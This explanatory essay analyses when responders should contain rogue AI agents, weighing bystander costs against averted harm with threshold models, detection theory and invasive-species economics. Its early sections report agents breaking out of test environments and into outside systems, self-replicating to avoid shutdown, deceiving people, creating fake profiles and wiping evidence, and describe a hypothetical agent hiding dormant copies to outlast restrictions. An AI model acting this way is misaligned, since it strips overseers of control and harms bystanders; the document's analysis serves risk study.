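# Visible containment costs and invisible prevented harms in the response to rogue AI

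## What is a rogue AI, and what does containing one involve?

A rogue AI is one or more AI agents acting outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct them. An agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, such as running code, opening accounts, sending messages and operating other software, often for hours with nobody watching. Most agents do roughly what their users want, but some do not. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, three of the largest AI companies admitted within a fortnight that their models had got into outsiders' computers.

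Containment is any measure that stops a rogue AI from operating or spreading, from suspending one account to shutting down a network. The responder is whoever decides on the measure, which may be an AI company, a platform, a cloud provider, a court or a government. Containment nearly always has costs, and some tend to fall on bystanders, meaning people and businesses that had no part in the rogue activity but lose an account, a server or a service they relied on. Its benefit is harm averted, which is the harm that would have occurred without the measure minus the harm that occurred with it. Bystanders can publicly describe what they lost, but nobody can directly observe harm averted. The question is whether this imbalance leads responders to do too little, too late, so that a rogue AI stays in place.

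Definitions of rogue AI differ mainly in how much damage they require. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended, and calls the system responsible a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Probably none of the incidents of 2026 would meet that test. Vermeer's looser definition is more useful here because much of the worry is about small problems becoming large ones. It excludes agents that a criminal runs on purpose, since somebody is directing them, although many of the measures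 against them are the same.

### Breaking in, breaking out and staying out

Headlines use the word "rogue" for events that differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, starts with breaking in, which means gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery, as human hackers and computer worms have done for decades. Breaking out means leaving a developer's closed test environment. Both happened in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

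In a full escape, agents run on computers that nobody supervises, find their own computing power and keep going after their developer has lost track of them. In October 2026 Sourbut still classed this as hypothetical, though perhaps near, along with an AI infiltrating an organisation as an insider. Nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining case since. Some of the necessary abilities have appeared in laboratory tests. Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and his colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves when a prompt told them, for instance, to avoid being killed, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). The experiment doesn't show whether the copies would have lasted long if anyone had tried to remove them. By the end of October Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, though Bonifacic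 (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, thought the threat less novel than it sounds.

Containment depends on who can shut the agents down. If agents break into a stranger's system from their developer's own servers, the developer can stop them, and hardly anyone else need notice. But once agents are running on thousands of other people's machines, every measure against them also affects the owners.

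Researchers were studying that second situation well before the incidents. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a threat model called rogue replication. As Longterm Wiki summarises it, agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and potentially grow to the equivalent of millions of people. METR was analysing what might become possible, and no AI model was close to doing it at the time.

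Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the concept of a rogue deployment. METR uses the term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. However, they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

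Agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people in order to finish the task, or to appear to, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. Wiblin (2026) says agents were most likely to want extra computing power, since an agent that runs out of its allowance fails its task. He adds that they would not have lasted, because surviving for weeks takes many correct steps without one disastrous mistake, and the agents of early 2026 made obvious mistakes and had poor strategic judgement.

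This is the best available evidence on robustness, but it is dated because it describes the models of February and March 2026. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and much stronger models have come out since. The finding also depends heavily on the qualifier "high-priority", because METR assessed what agents could withstand if a company tried hard to remove them from its own machines. No test of a model can show whether responders would try hard on machines that other people depend on.

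### The objection to the word

Some informed critics think "rogue" is the wrong word for anything that has happened so far. After the Hugging Face incident, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, objected that the models had formed no agenda of their own. He said people had built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, deliberately relaxed some of the security controls, and underestimated what the models would find. Haggstrom quotes this in *Going rogue* and accepts nearly all of it as fact, but denies that it is reassuring. In the field's best-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, an AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing the goal people gave it. If that AI "didn't go rogue" either, then people can't use the phrase to judge whether to worry.

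Higgins (2026) has a different complaint in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. He argues that calling OpenAI's agents rogue lets the company avoid blame. The agents reached into Australian and US government databases after failing at their assigned tasks, and Higgins sees no sign that OpenAI had forbidden them to. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly said that Anthropic's agents had done exactly what people told them to do. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into an exploited test environment, a misconfigured evaluation, a failure of trust between a coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled study. He places the weak point in ordinary infrastructure in all but the controlled study.

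Much of this seems right, but it does little to weaken the definition. An AI can act outside anyone's control without malice or a goal of its own, and badly built safeguards are one way control fails. Some of the agents also did more than follow orders. Fortune also reported findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that agents had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The critics' point does matter for who bears the cost of containment, however. If the typical incident is an engineering failure on a company's own premises, the company can usually fix it at its own expense, and there may be no sympathetic bystander whose losses must be weighed against the danger. An argument about visible victims applies only when agents run on, or work through, things that other people use.

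### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher grades containment by how much it disrupts critical infrastructure. His Class 0 covers everything up to the disruption of a single data centre, including closer monitoring, isolating a system and automatic kill switches. Suspending accounts also fits here. The AI company bears most of the cost, in lost computing time and lost sales, and its customers bear the rest. These sums are small for the economy as a whole, but they may be substantial for a small business owner whose account is suspended because an agent had been using it.

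Class 1 means restricting infrastructure. Responders shut down clusters of computers or whole cloud regions, cut or divide networks, and disable or recall autonomous robots. These measures disrupt everyone who rents from the same region or depends on the same network, almost all of whom are bystanders. Gruetzemacher thinks an outage lasting days could cause severe shortages because supply chains now rely so heavily on digital systems. He also expects little middle ground between the classes. An incident too large for one data centre probably involves copies of the AI in many places, so closing just two or three would seldom be an option. Responders may also not know which machines the AI is using, so they may have to disrupt systems indiscriminately.

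Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production. Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its own affairs, and says it should require the highest political authorisation and extremely confident verification of the threat. He concedes that reaching such confidence may take time, which is a problem for an emergency measure.

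None of these measures necessarily destroys the AI. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, containment only halts the incident, and a further step, threat neutralisation, has to remove the system before anyone relaxes the restrictions. Otherwise the danger returns at close to its former size. He describes a hypothetical agent that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent once the restrictions lift. The restrictions would therefore continue to affect bystanders for as long as the search lasted, and a lack of activity on the network wouldn't show whether the search had succeeded or the AI was dormant.

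### The extreme options

Vermeer examined which options would remain if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. His pessimism about these does not apply to local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he prefers wherever responders can identify the target.

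The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics on the ground. Under ideal conditions the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large computing facilities are likely to have good shielding. Each blast gives a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer works out that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the Earth's land about 150:

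0.10 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations.

Power grids would suffer badly, perhaps worse than the AI. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it is harder than it sounds. One option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that machines use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day. People would then be largely cut off, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another option is to make the large network operators withdraw the routing announcements that direct traffic, but most of those operators are probably outside the United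 States. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, although disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. That would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and the people hunting for the AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

Vermeer finds somewhat more promise in counter-AI tools, such as programs that multiply and starve the rogue AI of computing power, or that hunt it down and delete it. These would do much less harm to bystanders. But they are speculative, and a hunting program with enough freedom to succeed might be one that people could not control. Overall, he judges that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, even if the authorities accept great collateral damage. In the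 worst case, then, the measures that do the most visible harm would have very uncertain benefits.

### Entrenchment, and the argument in premises

A rogue AI is entrenched when removing it has become so costly that responders leave it in place. Gruetzemacher uses "entrenchment" more narrowly, to mean how deeply a system has embedded itself in critical infrastructure, and he combines that with how capable the system is. A capable AI that has just escaped has no spare copies and still depends on computers that people can identify. He calls this brief phase the self-exfiltration window. If the AI uses the time to embed itself, it becomes the worst case, a system that has prepared for every countermeasure. A swarm of agents with modest capabilities could also become entrenched, by copying themselves across so many cloud servers and household devices that they would be hard to eradicate.

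Under-response means doing less, or acting later, than a decision-maker who weighed everyone's gains and losses equally would. Leaving an entrenched AI alone is therefore not always under-response. If the only remaining remedy were a nuclear pulse, this decision-maker might well hold back too. The under-response would then have happened earlier, when stopping the AI would have done little damage.

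The case for expecting such failures runs as follows:

1. Containment hurts particular people and businesses, who know that they have suffered and who can say so.
2. The harm averted would have fallen thinly on many people, and if containment works it never happens, so it stays hypothetical.
3. Responders answer to customers, voters, courts and shareholders, who react to losses they can see and seldom reward prevention.
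4. Delay lets a rogue AI spread and lets other people come to depend on the systems it occupies, so removal costs more later than it would have cost at the start.
5. Under-response is therefore the normal outcome, and entrenchment is where it tends to lead.

Gruetzemacher, who approaches the question from planning, expects something similar. He writes that societies may be unlikely to use the most damaging measures unless they first become resilient enough to live through them. The safest course after a serious incident is to keep networks disconnected until new equipment has replaced the old, and he doubts that anyone would take it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. These are one researcher's judgements about events that have never occurred, and they concern the most drastic measures, where hesitation is easiest to defend. The argument above goes further,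 predicting that people will also hesitate to suspend accounts and close servers.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about delay. If waiting did no harm, a timid responder could correct the error a week later, and the bias would only be a nuisance. But if waiting makes containment more disruptive, each postponement makes the next one more tempting. The claim that averted harm stays invisible seems weaker. A rogue AI that has already emptied bank accounts has identifiable victims, and one frightening incident can make a possible catastrophe more vivid than a real outage. Responders who act on what the public can see would then do too much.

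## When is containment worth its cost?

Responders seldom know whether an incident will turn serious, so they have to act on probabilities. Let p be the probability of serious harm if nobody intervenes, H the size of that harm, e the share of it that containment would avert, and C the containment cost. Containment averts p × e × H of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when

p × e × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (e × H).

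A responder's action threshold is the lowest probability of serious harm at which it chooses to contain. For a responder that counts everyone's costs and benefits equally, this threshold is C ÷ (e × H), called the social threshold here.

Meteorologists have long used almost the same rule to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces this "cost-loss" model to papers by Murphy from 1966 and 1977. The model usually assumes that the precaution works perfectly, so e is 1. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely ($60 ÷ $600). Almost nine in ten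 of his alarms might then be false, and the villagers would still lose less than if they ignored him. So a long run of false alarms is not in itself evidence of over-response.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that rogue agents are working through 200,000 accounts at a cloud provider. Suspending an account costs its owner $100, so C is $20 million. The agents might do $1 billion of harm, and suspension would avert half of it. The social threshold is

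$20 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 4%.

A provider that always acted at exactly this level of suspicion would be wrong 24 times in 25. Over 25 such cases, it would impose $500 million of costs and prevent $500 million of harm in the one real case.

Even when the threshold is low, a vague suspicion may not justify containment, because p has to reflect how often such suspicions turn out to be right. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the situations a provider monitors is dangerous. Under Stephenson's condition for when acting on warnings is better than never acting, the provider's detector would have to be about 42 times as likely to flag a dangerous situation as a harmless one.

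### Blame and credit

A real responder does not feel all of these costs and benefits. Let b be the share of the containment cost that it feels as blame, and k the share of the harm averted that it receives as credit. It then acts only when

p > (b ÷ k) × C ÷ (e × H).

The responder's threshold depends only on the ratio of b to k. A responder that felt a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the benefit would have the same threshold as society. But if b is 1 and k is 0.1, the responder's threshold in the example is 40%, ten times society's. At a probability of 20%, containment would avert $100 million of harm on average and cost $20 million. The responder expects $10 million in credit and $20 million in blame, so it holds back, and society is $80 million worse off on average. If k were below 0.04, the responder would not act even if it were certain of the danger.

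Both praise for preventing harm and the blame a responder escapes by preventing it count toward k. If people reliably punish responders for disasters they could have stopped, k may be high even if nobody thanks them for a year without disasters. How much credit voters and officials actually give for prevention is an empirical question, and 0.1 is not an estimate of it. The value of b can also change, and compensating bystanders would probably lower it.

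A low k also doesn't require psychological bias. Epanchin-Niell's *Economics of invasive species policy and management* (2017) reviews research on harmful plants, insects and other species that spread through forests. Landowners tend to do too little about them because each bears only a small part of the damage, and much of the benefit of control goes to the neighbours. A cloud provider is in a similar position if agents on its servers mostly attack other companies. Making averted harm more visible would have a limited effect in that case, because the provider could see the harm and still leave others to bear it.

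The same formula produces over-response when people blame inaction more heavily than action. Suppose that after a frightening incident b falls to 0.2 and k rises to 1. The responder's threshold drops to 0.8%, below the social threshold of 4%. At a probability of 2%, it would suspend all 200,000 accounts, imposing $20 million in costs on others to avert an expected $10 million of harm. Somebody would have to measure b and k to determine whether the model predicts over-response or under-response.

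Departing from the simple social threshold can also be reasonable. Roulston and Smith consider what happens if people stop heeding warnings after too many false ones. Where precautions cost only 1% of the possible loss, the simple rule is to warn once the probability of the event reaches 1%, but if users are moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold can be about 30%. Raising the threshold to that level cuts average costs by more than half. The saving is under 5% when events are rare and users are very intolerant. The risk that people will ignore warnings matters more for a government that has to persuade thousands of owners to disconnect their machines than for a provider that can suspend accounts without asking anyone.

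Fear of very large losses, by contrast, lowers the threshold. Stephenson simulates a hazard that occurs about once in 30 days and costs a tenth as much to guard against as to suffer. A forecaster should accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days to minimize the average loss, but on 23% to limit the total loss in unusually bad months. If rogue AI could cause a catastrophe that a society would struggle to recover from, a threshold somewhat below 4% might be sensible.

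### What delay does to the threshold

So far we have assumed that nothing changes while the responder decides what to do. Suppose instead that the agents spread, so the number of affected accounts and the containment cost both double every two weeks, while H and e stay the same.

| Weeks of delay | Accounts affected | Containment cost | Social threshold | Responder's threshold (b = 1, k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
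| 0 | 200,000 | $20 million | 4% | 40% |
| 2 | 400,000 | $40 million | 8% | 80% |
| 4 | 800,000 | $80 million | 16% | above 100% |
| 6 | 1.6 million | $160 million | 32% | above 100% |
| 8 | 3.2 million | $320 million | 64% | above 100% |
| 10 | 6.4 million | $640 million | above 100% | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that no amount of evidence would justify containment. The responder reaches that point after about two and a half weeks. Society as a whole reaches it after a little over nine weeks, and from then on the rogue AI is entrenched.

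Waiting for proof can therefore make inaction correct. Suppose investigators begin with a 20% suspicion and raise it to 60% after eight weeks of good work. Containment was worthwhile at the start, when 20% was far above the 4% threshold. It no longer is, because the threshold has risen to 64%. An outsider who reviewed only the final decision would find nothing wrong with it. Even if the investigators became certain of the danger, containment would now bring a net benefit of $180 million, compared with $480 million if it had begun immediately.

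This result depends heavily on the assumption that H stays at $1 billion. If the potential harm also doubles every two weeks, it reaches $16 billion after eight weeks and the social threshold is still 4%, so removal is no harder to justify than it was at the start. If H doubles every four weeks, the threshold rises only to 16%. If H doubles every week, the threshold falls to 0.25% and the case for acting becomes much stronger, though far more harm may have occurred by then.

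The effectiveness of containment, e, probably falls as well. Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window, the short period before an escaped AI has made spare copies, implies that e is high at first and then drops. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over the eight weeks, the threshold would be 20% even if H doubled every two weeks, and far above 100% if H stayed constant.

So entrenchment requires the containment cost to outgrow the harm that containment could still prevent. This seems most plausible for agents that embed themselves in services people need and do little visible damage. An AI that destroyed more each week would become costlier to remove but also harder to tolerate.

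The doubling can't continue forever either. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* finds that damage from an invading species typically rises for 10 to 20 years, then levels off as the species fills the available space. If the agents in the example could reach at most 1.6 million accounts, the containment cost would stop rising at $160 million and the social threshold at 32%. Strong evidence would still justify removal, however late it came, but the responder with b = 1 and k = 0.1 would have given up long before.

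Gruetzemacher offers a simpler rule, which sets the threshold for each class of containment roughly in proportion to the damage that the containment itself causes. Like the formula, it requires a stronger case when C is higher. But his trigger is a level of societal damage, and damage already done is a poor guide to whether to act, because containment can't avert it. A provider that waited for $20 million of visible losses might find that containment now cost $80 million. His proposal to make society more resilient to shutdowns fits the model better, because resilience lowers C, and halving C would halve both the social threshold and the responder's.

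### The value of waiting

The social threshold compares acting now with never acting. Decision-makers can usually also wait and learn more, which can be the best option.

Return to the first day of the example, with a 20% probability of serious harm. Containing at once yields a net benefit of 0.2 × $500 million − $20 million, or $80 million on average. Suppose a two-week investigation would settle the matter completely, with H and e unchanged in the meantime. If the danger were real, containment would then cost $40 million and avert $500 million. If it were not, nobody would lose an account. The average benefit is 0.2 × $460 million, or $92 million, so waiting is better by $12 million. In general, waiting for a decisive answer pays when

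(1 − p) × C > p × (increase in C + loss of avertable harm).

The left side is the average saving from not containing a harmless system, and the right side is the average harm caused by responding late to a dangerous one.

With these numbers, the investigation could take up to about four and a half weeks before waiting became worse than containing immediately. But if e fell from 0.5 to 0.4 during the first two weeks, waiting would yield only $72 million and immediate containment would be better. A responder that gets little credit for averted harm has less time. If proof came after four weeks, the responder would face $80 million worth of blame and get only $50 million worth of credit, so it would do nothing.

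Real investigations rarely settle anything completely. Evidence comes in gradually, and much of it is noise. Statisticians study this situation as the problem of quickest detection, in which an observer watches a stream of data whose behaviour changes at some unknown moment and has to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many false ones. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for a basic version of the problem. After each observation, the observer updates the probability that the change has happened, and raises the alarm once that probability passes a fixed threshold.

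Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulate the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Their data are random noise whose average shifts by one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of the shift at each step. An observer who accepts a 12% chance of a false alarm detects the shift after about 7 observations on average. Cutting that chance to 0.6% doubles the delay to about 14, and cutting it to 0.06% raises it to about 19. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds roughly four and a half observations to the delay.

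How much that adds to the containment cost depends on how fast observations arrive. If investigators get one useful observation a day, a tenfold reduction in false alarms takes four and a half days, and the containment cost in the example grows by about 25%. At one a week, it grows nearly fivefold. Faint signals take far more observations to detect. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustration, detecting a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation takes around 500. An AI that behaves almost like an ordinary customer would produce this kind of faint signal.

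People who insist on few false alarms may not realise how high a threshold they are setting. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that the usual way to guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most α is to set the alarm threshold at 1 − α. Somebody who will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore waits for 95% certainty, which in the worked example is nearly 24 times the social threshold at the start.

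The best threshold also depends on how harmful delay is. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proves that a higher penalty for delay never justifies a later alarm if the penalty for a false alarm stays the same. In Liang's numerical example, the best threshold is 17% when each unit of undetected time is penalized half as much as a false alarm, 7% when it is penalized equally, and 1% when it is penalized five times as much.

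Much of this theory assumes that every period of delay costs the same. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015), for example, models a health authority that can announce an outbreak only once. It pays a fixed penalty for announcing too early and a constant amount for each period, typically a week, that it is late. That is probably too lenient for anything that spreads by copying itself. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative by the statistician H. Vincent Poor, in which the penalty for n periods of delay is

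(βⁿ − 1) ÷ (β − 1).

If each period of delay adds twice the penalty of the one before (β = 2), four periods add up to 15 units, compared with 4 under a constant penalty. A growing penalty like this has been suggested for systems where one change sets off a cascade, such as power grids and communication networks. Liang's theorem implies that it calls for earlier alarms than a constant penalty does.

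A delay penalty lowers the threshold here but raised it in the table because the responder is deciding at a different time. A responder who can still wait may end up never acting, so the option to wait can only raise the threshold from its break-even level of 4%. A larger delay penalty makes waiting less attractive, which brings the threshold back down towards 4% and gives the responder a reason to act early. After eight weeks of delay, the break-even level itself has risen to 64%, so the responder has less reason to act at all.

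### Timing in the control of invasive species

Economists who study biological invasions have faced this problem in real cases for decades. According to Epanchin-Niell's review, the best policy usually changes as an invasion grows, and tends to go from eradicating it, to slowing its spread, to eventually abandoning the attempt. Each step can be optimal when it is taken, even though the sequence closely resembles a rogue AI's path to entrenchment.

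She also finds that managers often "wait and see" when a new species appears, hoping to learn how damaging it is before they commit money. Economists have assessed this habit with real options theory, which places a value on being able to postpone an irreversible investment. If managers can later cancel a programme and recover part of its cost, waiting is hard to justify unless the species spreads slowly and predictably. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, similarly conclude that waiting makes sense when spread is slow and fairly certain, while fast and unpredictable spread calls for immediate action. Delaying action to study an unpredictable species is risky if it spreads fast, because it can get out of reach before the study is finished.

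Some cases do favour delay. *Integrating Spread Dynamics and Economics of Timber Production to Manage Chinese Tallow* simulated an invasive tree in the forests of the southern United States. Expected cost was lowest when control started once the tree had invaded 5% of the area. Starting earlier cost more in searching for scattered trees than it saved in damage. *Control of Invasive Species* recommends reducing the numbers of Miconia, another invasive tree, on the Hawaiian islands of Oahu, Maui and Hawaii but deferring the expense on Kauai.

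Search costs could matter for rogue AI too. Searching millions of machines for a handful of weak agents might well cost more than the damage they would do. But an agent that copies itself within days or weeks may not leave time to correct a mistake, whereas a tree can take years to spread. Unlike trees, agents can also hide from the people looking for them, so the case for early action is probably stronger for capable agents than for most plants.

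Responders can sometimes learn while they act. Epanchin-Niell cites work on the brown tree snake, in which catching snakes both reduces the population and reveals how large it is. Suspending a sample of suspect accounts could similarly show whether the activity stops or moves elsewhere. Surveillance can also save more than it costs. She and her colleagues estimated that a well-designed trapping programme for wood-boring and bark beetles in New Zealand could cut long-term costs by 40% compared with having no programme.

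### Reversible measures

A responder who can act provisionally doesn't have to choose between a costly mistake and a costly delay. Suppose the cloud provider can freeze the 200,000 accounts for two weeks for $2 million, a tenth of the cost of full containment, and that the freeze stops the agents from spreading while investigators settle the question. If the danger proves real, full containment still costs $20 million. The average benefit is

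0.2 × ($500 million − $20 million) − $2 million = $94 million.

That is better than containing outright ($80 million) and slightly better than waiting without a freeze ($92 million). If e would fall to 0.4 without the freeze, the freeze's advantage over waiting without one grows to $22 million. The freeze would be worthwhile even at a probability of about 0.4%, a tenth of the social threshold for full containment. A responder who treats every measure as final will therefore do too little, even if it weighs blame and credit perfectly.

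These figures overstate the case for the freeze because they are based on the assumptions that it works completely, that the investigation gives a clear answer, and that the cost is small. The provider can reverse a two-week freeze, but a business that misses its busiest fortnight may never get those customers back.

Gruetzemacher thinks that how reversible containment should be depends on what has gone wrong. For accidents, such as automated systems triggering one another, he favours circuit breakers, which trip automatically, separate the systems and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading in this way when prices collapse. He would not rely on a quick reset against an AI that is resisting control, since it could lie dormant until the freeze ended. In the model, that dormancy would lower p just as the measure expired, even though the AI was still not under control.

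## Do identifiable victims sway decisions more than statistical ones?

A responder holds back too often when the share of the containment cost it feels as blame (b) is larger than the share of the averted harm it receives as credit (k). One proposed reason for this gap is that people may care more about a shopkeeper with a name and a frozen account than about an unknown number of future victims. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to do more for a specific victim than for an unidentified or statistical one. If the effect were strong, b would be higher whenever the bystanders harmed by containment could be identified. Most of the classic evidence for the effect has collapsed in the past few years. Research on whether people are reluctant to harm someone they can identify has held up somewhat better, and it is closer to what responders do.

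### From Schelling to the charity experiments

In a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the death of a particular person evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", most of which disappears when the death is statistical. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, quote him and add what has become the standard example. When the toddler Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, strangers sent her family more than $700,000. That money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive care.

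Cases like this don't show that identification matters by itself, because the public also knew that the victim was a small child and could follow the rescue. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, examined four possible causes. Identified victims are more vivid. Their plight is certain, while a statistical victim's is only probable. People judge identified victims' cases after the event, when it is easier to see who is to blame. Finally, an identified victim is a group of one, so helping her helps everybody in the group, whereas 100 deaths spread across a country seem a small fraction of the population. Their tests strongly supported only this last explanation.

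Small and Loewenstein ran a laboratory experiment that identified victims without revealing anything about them. Each student began with $10 in tokens, and half of them lost it in a random draw. Those who kept their money could give some to one of the losers, identified only by a number. They gave an average of $3.42 if they drew the number just before deciding how much to give, and $2.12 if they drew it just after.

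A field experiment in Pittsburgh used the same idea. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each for completing a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described several families and said the charity either had already chosen which one would get the house or would choose later. Donations averaged $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, and the percentage of people who donated was 69.5% and 56.9%, respectively.

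The designs are clever, but the evidence is limited. The laboratory analysis covers only 76 gifts, and the experimenters assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, so a quirk of one session could look like an effect of the draw. The field result was only just statistically significant. When the researchers asked 42 other students about the two letters, those who read that the family had been chosen did not report significantly more sympathy or responsibility.

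Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, used a much stronger contrast. People who had just earned $5 read either about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali whose picture they saw, or about millions of hungry people in several African countries. They could then donate to famine relief. In the first of four experiments, with 121 participants, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. In the third, with 159 participants, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14, and people who saw Rokia together with the statistics gave $1.43.

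The first experiment also tested whether people would correct the inconsistency once they knew about it. Some participants read a short lesson explaining that people give more help to specific victims than to statistical ones. Their donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, but donations to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. If the same happened in a company's abuse team, a lecture on the identifiable victim effect would make staff less sympathetic to bystanders without making them care more about averted harm. That might still bring the ratio of b to k closer to one, but it would be an unattractive way to do so.

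### What happened when others repeated the work

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. It estimated that identifying the victim explained a 0.000 share of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.003. FORRT's public database of replications lists this as the only attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, and records it as a failure.

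Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 effects from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. Donations in the Rokia experiments had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of roughly 20 cents, compared with the original difference of $1.66. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they put the correlation at 0.002, a difference of less than one cent. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

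Another study repeated a well-known experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who had found that identifying sick children increases giving when there is one child but not when there are eight. Of the 2,003 Americans who completed the new study online, 1,835 remained after exclusions. Neither the number of children nor identifying them with names, ages and a picture detectably changed how much people said they would give. Participants did offer a little less when the named children were Russian than when they were American.

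Defenders of the effect can reply that participants in this second replication were spending an imaginary $5, and many chose the maximum, which could hide a difference. The replicators also used American online workers, whereas Kogut and Ritov had used Israeli students. The two failed replications share an author, so they are not fully independent. In the original meta-analysis, the correlation was above the overall average in studies with a single identified victim, where it was 0.10, and in studies that measured real donations. But selecting favourable subgroups after seeing the results can easily make a nonexistent effect look real, and one of the largest studies in the set, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of only 0.004.

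The meta-analysis left out Small and Loewenstein's 2003 experiments because their recipients did not count as victims under its criteria. Their finding that people give more when the recipient has already been chosen has therefore not failed in the same way. But it rests on two modest results, and I would be surprised if such a subtle effect held up when the effects of photographs and names did not.

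Newer research suggests that a victim's story is more persuasive than a victim's name. *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Krystia Reed, a psychologist at the University of Texas at El Paso, and her colleagues, who tested bills inspired by the deaths of teenagers. In one, nearly 80% of readers who saw the story supported monitoring devices for people on parole, compared with about 60% of those who read only the bill. In another, with 365 students, the researchers tested the name and the story separately. The story raised support substantially, but the name alone had no reliable effect. The story may persuade people partly by making the bill clearer. In a third experiment, on solitary confinement, several people who read only the legal text opposed the bill because they had misunderstood it.

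Some evidence also suggests that bare identification has an effect. Lewinsohn-Zamir and Ritov, in *Harnessing the Identifiability Effect to Enhance Public Support for Redistributive Taxes*, report two experiments in which minimal identification of a single recipient raised support for taxes that would benefit a whole group of anonymous people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. Still, the general claim that people favour identified victims needs much better evidence than it now has.

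### Harming a person instead of helping one

Even if people reliably donate more to identifiable victims, the effect would transfer poorly to shutdown decisions. Donors decide whether to give up money to help a stranger, whereas responders decide whether to hurt one group of strangers to protect another, and the people they can identify are the ones they would hurt.

Ritov and Garcia (2022) tested a much closer case in *Ventilator allocations*. They asked online participants to imagine running a hospital whose only ventilator was keeping an 83-year-old man alive when a 35-year-old man arrived who also needed it. Of 255 participants, 55.6% would move the ventilator to the younger man if neither patient was named, but only 42.6% if both were. Across their three experiments, with 1,074 participants, naming the patients reduced the share choosing the younger man by about 11 percentage points,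 with a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

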